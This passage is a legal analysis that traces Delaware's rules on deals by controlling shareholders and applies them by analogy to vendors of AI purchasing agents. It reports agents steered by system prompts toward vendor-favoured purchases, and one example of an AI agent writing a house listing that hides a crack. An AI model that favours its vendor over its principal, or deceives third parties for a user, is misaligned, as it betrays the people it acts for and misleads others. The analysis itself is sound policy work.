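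If the law permits such deals, it must still decide how to protect the minority. Zohar Goshen, a law professor at Columbia, distinguished two methods in *The Efficiency of Controlling Corporate Self-Dealing* (2003). The law can give the minority a veto, or it can let the controller proceed without their consent as long as they are paid a price that a court considers fair. A homeowner has the first kind of protection against a neighbour who wants to buy the house, and the second kind against a government that wants to build a road through it.

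Shareholders with a veto may block a good deal to extract more money, or approve a bad one because they don't understand it. Compensation avoids holdouts but relies on judges to value a business, which is slow, expensive and prone to error. The choice between the two methods also affects who keeps the gains from a deal. Suppose the minority's shares are worth $20 each and a merger with the controller would add $6 to the value of each. With a veto, the minority can hold out for part of the $6. A court that awards fair value might give them little more than $20, because Delaware's statute on valuing shares in a merger excludes value arising from the merger itself. Courts read that exclusion narrowly, however. Delaware has used both methods, and much of its case law concerns how to combine them.

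### When judges stop deferring to the board

*Leaving Delaware?* (Goshen and Stein, 2025) quotes a state figure that more than 66% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, have their legal home in Delaware. Most Delaware companies are headquartered elsewhere. Shareholders bring their claims to the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes and has no juries. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

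Most business decisions fall under the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted faithfully. If a board honestly and carefully decides to build a factory that turns out to be useless, the shareholders cannot make the directors pay for it. Goshen and Stein defend this as a sensible division of work, in which courts deal with conflicts of interest and shareholders replace bad managers.

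That remedy is of little use against a controller, because minority shareholders can't vote out a board that the controller elects. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court gave another reason for treating controllers differently. Judges normally defer to the board and the disinterested shareholders, but when a controller is on both sides of a deal, its influence compromises both groups. The court then examines the deal itself.

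Courts review a deal between a company and its controller under the entire fairness standard, the strictest in corporate law, which normally requires the controller to prove that both the process and the price were fair. The standard applies only when the controller gets something that other shareholders don't. A dividend that pays the same on every share doesn't trigger the standard, even if the controller declared it to meet its own need for cash.

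The choice of standard often matters more than the verdict. Under the business judgment rule, a judge can dismiss a weak case before the two sides exchange evidence. Under entire fairness, a case usually survives that stage, so the defendants face expensive litigation and possibly a trial.

### The $24 study

Delaware courts still take their definition of fairness from the state supreme court's decision in *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc.* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of UOP, an industrial company. The two had bargained over the price of that stake in 1975. Signal offered $19 a share, UOP wanted $25, and they settled on $21, when the shares were trading at just under $14. In 1978 Signal had spare cash and decided to buy the rest of UOP, again offering $21 a share, through a cash-out merger, which forces the remaining shareholders to exchange their shares for money.

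Two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's data to study the purchase for Signal. They concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal would earn a return of 15.7% at $21 and 15.5% at $24. For the minority, the extra $3 on each of their 5.7 million shares was worth more than $17 million. Signal's outside directors saw the study, but UOP's outside directors and shareholders did not.

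Nobody at UOP pressed for more than $21. The chief executive, whom Signal had installed, called the proposed range of $20 to $21 "generous". Lehman Brothers, UOP's investment bank, had only a few days to judge whether the price was fair. The partner in charge, who was also a UOP director, came to the board meeting with a draft opinion that left the price blank. The board approved the merger within four business days of Signal's first announcement. Holders of 51.9% of the minority's shares later voted for it.

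The court divided fairness into two parts. Fair dealing concerns the process, including who started the deal and when, how the parties negotiated, what the controller disclosed and how it obtained approval. Fair price concerns the company's assets, earnings, market value, prospects and anything else that affects what the shares are worth. Judges weigh the two together, though price may count for more where there is no fraud.

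Signal had not dealt fairly. The court held that an informed vote by the minority would have shifted the burden of proof to the shareholder who was suing, but these voters did not know about the $24 figure, so the court called their approval "meaningless". It sent the case back for a new valuation by more modern methods, without deciding that $21 was too low. Signal had offered almost 50% more than the market price of $14.50, but that alone did not establish that $21 was fair.

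The judges wrote in a footnote that the result might have been entirely different if UOP's outside directors had formed an independent committee and negotiated with Signal at arm's length.

### An ultimatum at $15.50

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems, Inc.* (1994) was mainly about the effect of such a committee. Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch, a telephone equipment maker, and the courts found that it controlled the company in practice. Alcatel first proposed that Lynch merge with an Alcatel affiliate. A committee of three independent directors rejected the terms, so Alcatel offered to buy the rest of Lynch for $14 a share.

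The committee asked for $17. Alcatel raised its offer to $15, then $15.25 and finally $15.50. It warned that if the committee refused the last offer, it was ready to make a hostile bid at a lower price. Lynch could not turn to another buyer, because a merger needed 80% of the votes and Alcatel could block it. The committee voted unanimously to accept. One member later testified that he had not thought $15.50 was fair but had seen no alternative.

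The court held that if an independent committee or an informed majority of the minority shareholders approves the deal, the burden of proof shifts to the shareholder who sues, who must show that the deal was unfair. Entire fairness remains the standard, though, because the controller will still be in charge after the vote. Shareholders may worry that if they refuse, the controller will stop paying dividends or return with a worse offer. The judges reasoned that even when independent directors negotiate, no court can be certain that the terms match what unrelated parties would have agreed to.

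In this case the burden did not shift. The committee had turned down three offers, but its bargaining power ended when it gave in to Alcatel's ultimatum. Alcatel therefore had to prove that the merger was fair. According to Quimbee's *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Sys., Inc. (Lynch II)*, a summary of the 1995 sequel, it succeeded, so the price stood.

### Both protections at once

Shifting the burden of proof helped controllers only modestly, since the case would still go ahead. Controllers also had little reason to offer the minority both a committee and a vote. As the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re MFW Shareholders Litigation* (2013) records, some lawyers read *Lynch* to mean that a controller who granted both would risk losing the vote without gaining any further advantage in court.

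On appeal in the same case, the Supreme Court changed that incentive. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), it held that the business judgment rule would apply to a controller's buyout if the deal met six conditions, which the judges set out again in *Rutledge*:

1. The controller makes the deal conditional on approval by both a special committee and a majority of the minority. It must commit to this before serious negotiations begin, or it could offer the minority a vote later in return for a lower price.
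2. The special committee is independent.
3. The committee can choose its own advisers and can refuse the deal for good. Lynch's committee had its own bankers and lawyers, but Alcatel's threat left it unable to refuse.
4. The committee takes proper care in negotiating a fair price. A quick look at a bank's letter, as at UOP, would not be enough.
5. The minority's vote is informed, so shareholders must have the facts that matter to their decision, such as Signal's $24 study.
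6. Nobody coerces the minority.

The two approvals make up for each other's weaknesses. A committee can negotiate a better offer, which thousands of scattered shareholders can't do. If the committee's members are too close to the controller or give way under pressure, the shareholders can still reject the deal. A controller that met all six conditions could have a lawsuit dismissed at the start. If it missed one, the court went back to reviewing the deal for entire fairness. Noreuil, Massengill and Stanger, lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, observe in *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* that companies often lost this protection through inadvertent or technical breaches of the rule on timing.

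All these cases involved buyouts of the minority. In *Match Group* (2024), the Supreme Court extended the framework to every deal in which a controller stands on both sides and receives a benefit that the other shareholders don't share. This covered asset sales and pay packages as well as mergers. A committee or a vote alone would shift the burden of proof, but only both together would restore the business judgment rule. The court also required every committee member to be independent.

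In Goshen's terms, controllers could now, under Delaware law, either give minority shareholders a real veto, with a committee to bargain for them, or be ready to prove in court that the terms were fair.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

In 2024, before *Match Group* was decided, the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas, and other companies with powerful founders left for Nevada. Delaware's legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation law. The governor signed it on 25 March 2025.

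Under the new text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a controller's deal is safe from claims of breach of fiduciary duty if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, the disinterested shareholders approve it, or it is fair to the company and its shareholders. Only going-private deals, in which the controller buys out the minority, still need both approvals to avoid a review of fairness.

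| | After *Match Group* (2024) | Since Senate Bill 21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deal with a committee or a vote | Entire fairness, with the burden on the plaintiff | No damages or equitable relief |
| Going-private deal with both | Business judgment rule | No damages or equitable relief |
| Votes needed | Majority of all disinterested shares | Majority of disinterested votes cast |
| Deadline for promising the vote | Before serious negotiations | When the deal goes to shareholders |
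| Committee members | All must be independent | The board must have found all disinterested, but a court may disagree about some |

Equitable relief means court orders, such as an injunction, that stop a deal or undo it. If a controller has neither approval, the court still reviews the deal's fairness, and Noreuil and colleagues expect judges to test process and price much as they did before.

The committee needs at least two members and the power to negotiate and to reject the deal. It must know the material facts, including the controller's interest, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If a court later finds that one member had a conflict, the approval still counts as long as a majority of the disinterested members supported it.

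Plaintiffs will also find it harder to show such a conflict. When the board of a listed company has decided that a director meets the stock exchange's criteria for independence, a court must presume that the director is disinterested. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome the presumption. Nomination by the controller is not, by itself, evidence against the presumption.

The new voting rule can require far fewer minority votes than the old one. Only 56% of the minority's shares took part in UOP's 1978 vote, so holders of about 28% of the minority's shares could have supplied a majority of the votes cast. The rule that Senate Bill 21 replaced, which the courts adopted long after Signal's merger, would have required more than 50% of the minority's shares.

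The law also protects controllers from damages for carelessness alone and makes it harder to treat someone with less than half the votes as a controller. It also applies to past deals, unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025.

Some claims survive even when a deal has the required approval. Shareholders can still seek equitable relief if the company broke its own charter or bylaws, and can sue anyone who knowingly helped a director breach a fiduciary duty. In *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), three practising lawyers doubt that these claims will always help in time. Delaware courts have long told shareholders to investigate before they sue, and the deal may close before they finish. A shareholder who acts quickly to stop it may have to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted, and not everyone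 can afford that.

### Rutledge v. Clearway

Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, Inc., challenged it. Clearway had bought an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho from its majority shareholder, and Rutledge said it had overpaid. The price rose from $107 million to $117 million by the time the deal closed. A committee that the board considered independent had approved the purchase, but the minority shareholders never voted on it.

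Under *Match Group*, the committee could at most have shifted the burden of proof, and a court would still have examined the price. Under the new section 144, a valid committee approval would defeat a challenge to the deal. The deal had closed before the law changed, but Rutledge sued afterwards, so the new rules applied to his case.

Rutledge made two constitutional arguments. Delaware's constitution protects the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction over equity, the branch of law that includes fiduciary duties, and he argued that the legislature had unlawfully reduced that jurisdiction by taking away the court's remedies. He also argued that his claim was property, which the legislature could not destroy retroactively.

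The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. On the first, it distinguished a court's power to hear a case from the law the court applies. The legislature may not take away equity jurisdiction without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere. In a 1951 case, a wife whose husband had abandoned her asked the Court of Chancery for support, and the husband argued that only the new Family Court could hear her claim. The judges let her case continue because they found the Family Court's remedy inadequate. Senate Bill 21, by contrast, did not send Rutledge's claim to another court. Chancery can still hear it and decide whether the committee's approval meets the statute's requirements.

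The judges added that the legislature had often changed the outcome of fiduciary claims. For example, after the court held directors personally liable for gross negligence in 1985, the legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from such damages. If Rutledge were right, that law and several others would be in doubt too.

On the second question, the court thought it "highly questionable" that Rutledge had lost a property right. He could still sue, and an expectation that the law will stay the same is not property. Even if he had lost one, a retroactive economic law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

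The first answer is persuasive on jurisdiction, but it may not help a shareholder who can bring a claim and then learns that no remedy is available. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Will the Courts or the Legislature Ultimately Shape Delaware Corporate Law?* (2025), written before the ruling, acknowledged that the bill strained the boundary between legislature and court but accepted that the legislature could modernise the law. The ruling did not settle whether Clearway had overpaid. The company's general counsel said in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) that it would keep fighting the underlying claims in the Court of Chancery.

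### Is one approval enough?

Bainbridge had called for a change before the legislature acted. He argued that the courts had become reflexively suspicious of controllers, applied entire fairness to too many deals and questioned the independence of directors too readily. He thought the resulting cost and uncertainty discouraged useful deals and investment. Part of his evidence comes from off-the-record interviews with lawyers who sue companies and lawyers who defend them. One asked why anyone would advise a founder-controlled company in Silicon Valley to go public in Delaware. The interviews are good evidence of lawyers' opinions, but they don't show how many worthwhile deals the old rules prevented.

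Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the bill for the state, notes that business groups and officials who supported it also wanted to protect Delaware's position as the leading corporate home and the fees that come with it. That may be a legitimate aim for a legislature, but it is not evidence that the bill helps minority shareholders. Controllers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so a state that competes for companies has a reason to please them.

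Critics mainly object that the new law relies on approvals that may not be independent. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144*, a teaching text, calls it "decidedly less protective of minority shareholders" and describes the new test of directors' independence as close to a box-ticking exercise. Courts that looked closely at supposedly independent directors had often found that they had deep ties to the person with the conflict. The text also questions whether companies were about to leave Delaware in large numbers, or whether Musk had stirred up the alarm.

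The critics have the stronger argument that the new law weakens protection for minority shareholders, though the old rules may still have cost more than they were worth. *Lynch* kept judicial review because a controller can influence both committees and voters, and the new law does not remove that influence. A controller that uses only a committee no longer has to give the minority a veto or prove to a court that the price was fair. In Goshen's terms, the minority loses both kinds of protection and depends on a few directors to refuse a bad deal on its behalf. If those directors are informed, independent and willing to refuse, the minority may do as well as before at a lower cost. Disclosure, independent approval and fairness review are the three safeguards to test on vendor-controlled AI agents.

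## Whether a vendor controls an agent as a controlling shareholder controls a company

Delaware's rules on committees, votes and fairness apply only when the shareholder on the other side of the deal counts as a controller. Ordinary shareholders owe the company nothing and may vote purely in their own interest, but a controller must also consider the other shareholders. Whether an AI vendor is comparable to a controller therefore depends on what control is and whether the vendor has anything like it.

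### Three kinds of control

A shareholder with more than half the votes controls a company even without using them, because he can replace the directors and decide any merger that needs a shareholder vote.

A minority shareholder has general control if his influence over the business puts him, in practice, in the same position as a majority owner. Alcatel had this kind of control over Lynch. Pollman and Will (2025) point out in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* that Alcatel had also prevailed on matters unrelated to the buyout, such as the managers' pay contracts and a proposed acquisition.

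Courts later recognised that a shareholder who does not run a company may still control a single transaction by dominating the board during that deal. Judges look for the shareholder's ties to the managers or advisers who present options, supply information and make recommendations to the board, and for contract rights that block the alternatives. An AI agent does much of the same advisory work for its principal.

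### A controller with 21.9%

In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) relied on this last kind of control. Elon Musk was Tesla's chief executive and chairman and owned 21.9% of the company in 2018, when the board granted him the pay package that the Court of Chancery later struck down. With that stake, he would win any vote in which about a third of the other shareholders' votes went his way. But McCormick gave more weight to how the directors had dealt with him.

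Musk proposed the size of the package, and the board did not seriously consider any other until he lowered it himself months later. He called this "me negotiating against myself". He set the timetable or made late proposals before six of the ten meetings where directors discussed the package. Tesla's general counsel, a main go-between for Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The committee's chair testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

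McCormick found that Musk controlled Tesla at least for this transaction, but left open whether he controlled it generally. The other shareholders had approved the package with 73% of the votes cast, but their approval did not shift the burden of proof because Tesla had wrongly described key directors as independent.

The appeal did not settle whether McCormick was right about control. In *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay package and awarded the plaintiff nominal damages. The judges held that cancelling the package was the wrong remedy because Musk had spent six years meeting its targets and no order could put him back where he started. They mentioned their "varying views on the liability determination" and decided the case without resolving them. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Ruling Mollifies Controllers, Shields Chancery* (2026)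 treats the finding of control as intact, while Bell, Kristy and colleagues (2026), in *Open for Business*, emphasise that the appeal did not address the substance of McCormick's reasoning. Both descriptions are accurate, because the judges neither reversed nor endorsed the finding.

### The dispute over single-deal control

Pollman and Will argue that Delaware courts came to recognize control over a single transaction by mistake. *Lynch* was about Alcatel's general control, but in 2000 a judge cited it, without explanation, for the idea that a shareholder could take on duties for one deal only. Three rulings in 2006 then relied on that opinion, on *Lynch*, or on one another.

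They also find the doctrine circular. A court is supposed to choose a standard of review and then use it to judge the shareholder's conduct, but here the conduct determines the standard. And a small shareholder can't know before a deal whether a judge will later call him a controller.

J. Travis Laster, who serves with Will as a judge on the Court of Chancery, disputes part of this history. His *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) shows that American courts have judged control by actual influence for more than a century. In 1938, for example, the Court of Chancery found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft with about 11% of its shares because he was also its president and chairman. Laster's cases support looking at many sources of influence, which isn't quite the same as finding control over one deal, so his account and Pollman and Will's may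 both be largely right.

The complaint about unpredictability is weaker when applied to an AI vendor, because the vendor knows before any purchase what it sells and what instructions it has given its agent.

In 2025 the legislature adopted the narrower view. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a controlling shareholder must meet one of three tests:

- It holds a majority of the votes.
- It has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board.
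- It holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial authority, which together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Affiliates' shares count towards these thresholds, and nobody outside the definition "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder". Musk's 21.9% would have been too little. Some law professors maintain that the older case law still applies to people outside the definition. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The professors can point out that the definition applies "for purposes of this section", but their view is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of everyone else.

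An AI vendor usually meets none of these tests. It has no votes in the firms it serves, and a consumer has no shares or board. So the comparison has to rest on the reasons for regulating controlling shareholders.

### The comparison as an argument

No court decision or legal study discussed here treats an AI vendor as a controller. The argument below is an analogy and not a statement of existing law:

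1. The vendor can direct the agent's choices.
2. The vendor gains from some of those choices in ways the principal does not share.
3. The principal cannot observe this or block it.
4. The resulting deals therefore deserve the kind of scrutiny that a controller's deals receive.

Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche came close to this argument in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020). They argued that when boards use technology, conflicts of interest move to whoever controls it, and that people who hoped software would remove those conflicts were comparing ideal machines with flawed humans. They were writing about how companies govern themselves, but extending their point to a purchasing agent would place the conflict with its vendor.

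In this analogy, the agent is like the board, which makes decisions for others, and the principal is like the company and its minority shareholders, who bear the loss.

### Can the vendor direct the agent?

In some ways a vendor has more power over its agent than a controlling shareholder has over a board. Directors can refuse, as Lynch's committee did at first, but a vendor can retrain or replace a model that won't comply. It may not need to, since a suggestion in the system prompt swayed most models in Wu and colleagues' flight test.

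However, a vendor can't foresee everything its agent will do. Google, for example, had no obvious reason to want the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference between rows of products. Corporate law treats a majority owner as controlling a company because he has the power to decide, even if he doesn't foresee everything the company will do. For a minority owner, it has usually required proof that he actually used his influence. The vendor resembles the majority owner here because its power comes with its position.

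A harder objection is that an AI vendor whose agent handles a firm's purchasing may run part of the business without controlling the firm's decisions. This objection draws on a case involving the investment firm KKR, whose affiliate ran the daily business of KKR Financial Holdings when that company agreed to merge with KKR. As Laster notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the court did not accept that KKR controlled the company's board, because the complaint gave no good reason to think the directors could not judge the merger freely.

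This objection holds when people at the firm make a real choice. If the manager in the hosting case compares all three services before approving one, the vendor does not control the purchase, however much of the work its agent did. If the manager sees only the $1,200 service, or the agent buys it without asking, nobody at the firm has judged the alternatives.

### Does the vendor gain something the principal does not?

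Section 144 covers transactions that give a controller "a financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally". The vendor's $300 from the hosting sale would easily meet a test like this, as would a commission from another seller.

It is less clear who benefits when a vendor spends less on computation for each task. The vendor might keep the savings, or competition might force it to share them with principals by lowering the subscription price. Similarly, the vendor could use what it learns from one firm's purchases to improve the agent for every customer or to compete with that firm's suppliers.

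For many tasks, the vendor gains nothing from the agent choosing one option over another. A vendor that sells no hosting and takes no commission, for example, earns the same whichever hosting service the agent picks. The comparison with a controlling shareholder therefore applies only to choices that could benefit the vendor.

### Can the principal see it or stop it?

Vendor control is the easiest of the three premises to overstate. A principal can often block a purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet allows. The Alexa customer who named the headphones and the price in advance left Amazon little room to exploit her.

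But a power to refuse protects people only if they know what they are refusing. UOP's minority shareholders voted without knowing about Signal's $24 study, and a principal who can't see the options her agent left out is in a similar position. Even checking the recommendation carefully may not help if the bias is in the agent's questions, as it was in Li's experiment.

More accurately, the principal often cannot make an informed refusal. That depends on the principal as well as the agent. A large company can run the same request through several agents and compare the results, which a person booking one holiday is unlikely to do.

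### Where the comparison is weakest

Even if all three premises hold, a vendor differs from a controlling shareholder in ways that affect how much scrutiny its deals deserve.

| | Controlling shareholder | AI vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands between it and the decision | A board with duties of its own | The principal, if she reviews the choice |
| Its share of the loss from a bad deal | In proportion to its shares | None directly |
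| How the other side can leave | Sell the shares | Change vendor |
| Typical decisions | Few and large | Many and small |

*Control and Its Discontents* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2025) opposes a broad definition of control partly because a shareholder's wishes have no effect on the company until the directors or the other shareholders act on them. This reason does not apply to an AI agent, which has no independent directors to resist the vendor. But Delaware's safeguards also depend on a board, which supplies the members of a special committee. Someone would have to create a substitute for the board before those safeguards could work for an agent's purchases.

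A vendor's conflict of interest is worse because it owns no shares in the firm, though a lawyer might see that as a reason not to compare it to a controlling shareholder. Ownership gives a shareholder the votes to control a company, but it also restrains him because he shares in the company's losses. The investor in the warehouse deal bore part of the overpayment himself, whereas the hosting vendor bears none of the firm's loss and so has less reason to hold back. A Delaware court has also described a fiduciary as someone who "controls something she does not own", in a 2021 opinion that Pollman and Will quote. Whether control of an agent creates a legal duty is a separate question.

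The principal's freedom to leave is a better reason for treating vendors more leniently. Someone paying $20 a month for an agent can cancel, while a shareholder in a cash-out merger has to give up his shares. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon want courts to rely more on markets to discipline controllers, and a market with several competing agents could discipline vendors too, but only for faults that customers notice. A firm may switch agents after finding that it has overpaid for hosting, but it has no reason to switch if the hosting works and it never sees the other prices. Switching may also be hard once the firm has connected the agent to its accounts and software.

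No firm would convene a committee or bring an ordinary lawsuit over $200 a month. But if the same agent steered 50,000 firms the same way, they would together overpay by $10 million a month, as much as the listed company overpaid for the warehouse.

Some kinds of scrutiny are also easier because an agent makes similar choices thousands of times, so an investigator can look for a pattern. A merger happens once, and a court can only estimate what unrelated parties would have agreed to. With an agent, it would make more sense to examine the instruction or training behind the pattern than to examine each choice separately.

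Fisch and Davidoff Solomon propose an intermediate level of review when a controller has plausibly distorted a board's process. A similar standard would fit vendors better than entire fairness review. The comparison with controlling shareholders justifies asking how the agent reached a choice and whether the terms were fair, but not holding a trial over every purchase.

### When several companies share control

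The company with the power to steer an agent may not be the one with an incentive to do so. Anthropic shaped the general behaviour of one of the models behind Amazon's shopping assistant, but Amazon runs the shop and profits from the sales. Amazon therefore has an interest in the assistant recommending Amazon products, and it has a more direct means than Anthropic of influencing those recommendations.

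Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, shareholders who do not control a company individually form a "control group" if an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them makes them jointly a controlling shareholder. By analogy, a developer and a deployer that agreed to promote each other's products could count as one vendor. A contract to supply a model would not be enough, just as two shareholders do not form a control group merely by doing business with each other.

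This approach misses some conflicts. Suppose a company that runs a hotel search tool inserts a paid suggestion into its results, and the deployer neither knows about it nor earns anything from it. Neither looks like a controller, because the tool company has no power over the rest of the agent and the deployer, which does, has no interest in the suggestion. The principal may still end up in the sponsored hotel.

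The principal may share control by choosing the agent's tools, setting a spending limit or writing detailed instructions. Each of these leaves fewer choices to the vendor.

### Rented models, downloaded models and partners

Many firms rent access to a model and build their own agent on it. The firm writes the system prompt and connects the tools, while the model's developer controls training and updates. Catal and colleagues' experiments were close to this arrangement, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, and the results suggest that the developer's products can benefit without any instruction from the developer. But the firm can override any preference for those products by naming the service it wants, so the developer can at most influence the choices the firm leaves open.

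A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines takes over almost all control from the developer, who can no longer change the model, see the firm's data or decide how much computation a task receives. The developer is like a founder who wrote a company's bylaws and then sold all his shares. His rules may still favour him, but he no longer controls the company. The model may also still favour its developer's products. That bias is closer to a product defect than to a controlling shareholder's deal with the company, because the firm has a fixed copy that it can test as often as it likes and retrain if necessary.

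Some vendors are linked to the seller they favour only by a commercial agreement, not by common ownership, but this makes little difference to the comparison. If a controlling shareholder had his company buy a warehouse from a stranger who secretly paid him $1 million for arranging the sale, he would receive a benefit that the other shareholders did not. An AI vendor that earns a commission from an unrelated hotel chain is in a similar position.

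The hotel chain, however, would not become a controller just by paying. In a 2006 case that Pollman and Will discuss, the court did not accept that a shareholder's contractual right to block dividends made it a controller. The chain might become one if its contract let it write the instructions the agent follows when comparing hotels.

### A private equity firm on both sides

Corporate law can apply directly when a private equity firm has a stake in the company that sells the agents. Private equity firms raise money from investors to buy companies, called portfolio companies, and aim to sell them at a profit. According to National Law Review's *Private Equity’s AI Bet* (2026), OpenAI formed a venture worth roughly $10 billion, called DeployCo, with TPG, Brookfield, Bain and others to spread its tools across their portfolios. Anthropic announced a $1.5 billion venture with Blackstone, Hellman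 & Friedman and Goldman Sachs that would start with those firms' portfolio companies.

Suppose a private equity firm owns 70% of a manufacturer and 15% of an AI venture, and the manufacturer buys AI purchasing agents from the venture. Managers and outside investors own the other 30% of the manufacturer. The firm controls the manufacturer by votes alone, and it benefits from the sale in a way that the other shareholders do not. If the manufacturer is a Delaware corporation, the purchase is a controlling shareholder's transaction under section 144.

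The private equity firm may have little reason to overcharge the manufacturer. If the manufacturer overpays by $1 million, the firm bears $700,000 of that and gets back at most $150,000 through the venture. Its incentives change if the two stakes belong to different funds, because one fund's investors may gain while the other's lose. The firm may also want its portfolio companies to adopt the agents early, even if they don't need them, so that the venture can attract other customers.

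The manufacturer needs approval from either a committee or the other shareholders to protect the purchase from a challenge. A director who works for the private equity firm probably wouldn't count as disinterested. The strong presumption that favours directors of listed companies doesn't apply if the manufacturer is unlisted. If the private equity firm owns all the shares, there are no minority shareholders to protect.

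A private equity firm with a smaller stake is harder to classify. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) wrote that, under the older rule, an investor with less than half the shares could be a controller if it exercised actual control over the company or the specific transaction. Under the 2025 definition, an investor with 25% of the votes would normally not be a controller unless it had the right to choose most of the board or formed a control group with others.

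Section 144 covers the manufacturer's purchase of the agents because the private equity firm is on both sides. That alone does not bring the agents' later purchases under the section. If the agents later favour a cloud service that benefits OpenAI or Anthropic but not the private equity firm, the company that gains is not a controlling shareholder of the manufacturer. The committee's approval of the agents, even on excellent terms, could leave that conflict unaddressed.

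## Whether the vendor owes the principal loyalty

A Delaware court reviewing a controller's deal enforces a duty that the controller already owes to the company and its other shareholders. An independent committee or a fair price gives the controller a defence against the claim that it broke that duty. An ordinary seller needs no such defence. A company that sells hosting on its own website may charge $1,200 for a service that rivals offer for $1,000, and a customer who pays the higher price usually has no claim against it. If an AI vendor owes its principals no more than that company owes its customers, it can ignore corporate law's safeguards.

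### What agency law asks of an agent

Agency law is the most obvious place to look for a stronger duty. American courts developed it case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which is not binding but which courts often follow. An agency relationship arises when two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control.

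Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that with a general duty of this kind, the principal does not have to foresee and forbid every way the agent might cheat. The hosting firm, for example, should not have to write "do not pick your own company's service if an equivalent one is cheaper". The Restatement also contains four more specific rules, which the table applies to the hosting vendor, assuming the vendor is legally the firm's agent.

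| Section | What the agent may not do | What this would forbid the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Profit from a third party through the principal's transactions | Taking a commission from the first rival |
| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one | Selling the firm its own hosting |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help its competitors | Selling the firm's customers a service that the firm offers |
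| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes | Raising its price after learning the firm's budget |

Section 8.03 is stricter than Delaware's rule for controllers. A controller may sell to its company without anyone's approval if it can prove the terms are fair. An agent who sells to his principal without her consent breaches his duty even at a fair price, so the hosting vendor would be in breach whether it charged $1,000 or $1,200.

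### Software cannot owe the duty

The program that picks the hosting service cannot be the firm's agent in this legal sense. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, an agent has to be an individual, an organisation, a government or another entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Software cannot hold rights or owe obligations, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it also has no assets from which to pay a judgment.

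After Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held the airline liable in 2024. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find the airline's argument predictable and think nobody should encourage it. They warn that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their own liability for what it does. A vendor could then profit from its agent's choices while the principal could sue only the program, which has no money.

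### The vendor as the legal agent

A vendor is an organisation with legal capacity, so section 1.04 does not rule it out as an agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper by Cheong and co-authors, describes a hypothetical literary agency called LitAI that uses AI agents to pitch manuscripts to publishers. An author who signs up may have an agency relationship with LitAI, though not with its software. By contrast, a traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a seat under $300 is only a customer dealing with the airline's representative. The two companies differ in whom they have agreed to represent, even though their programs could be identical.

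Many real agents fall between these two. Alexa for Shopping works inside Amazon's store, where a customer might expect a shop assistant, but it also places orders for her with other retailers. A Dot that compares sellers and spends its owner's money looks more like LitAI.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts will treat vendors as agents, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. That reason is open to question. The Restatement, as quoted by Desai and Riedl, describes control as the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. A subscriber can instruct a Dot and cancel her subscription. She can't tell OpenAI which model to run, but someone who hires a human broker also leaves him to decide how to search. She will find it harder to show that the vendor agreed to act for her, because the vendor writes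 the terms of service and can describe itself there as a mere supplier of software.

Even a vendor that accepts the role of agent can narrow its duties by contract. Courts generally uphold such terms if the principal has agreed to them, according to *Agents Aren't Agents*. However, users of large platforms routinely agree to terms they have no power to negotiate. Some professions have duties that no contract can remove. California, for instance, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split their fees with the employers who hire their clients. No comparable law covers most of the work that AI agents do, such as managing email.

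### Several companies giving the orders

*Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that an AI agent's structure divides its loyalty. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the company that adds instructions and the user all impose rules on it, and the program has no natural inclinations apart from those rules. Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a seller asks for a description of a house that leaves out a crack. A human estate agent refuses because she could lose her licence, but an AI agent without safety rules writes the false description.

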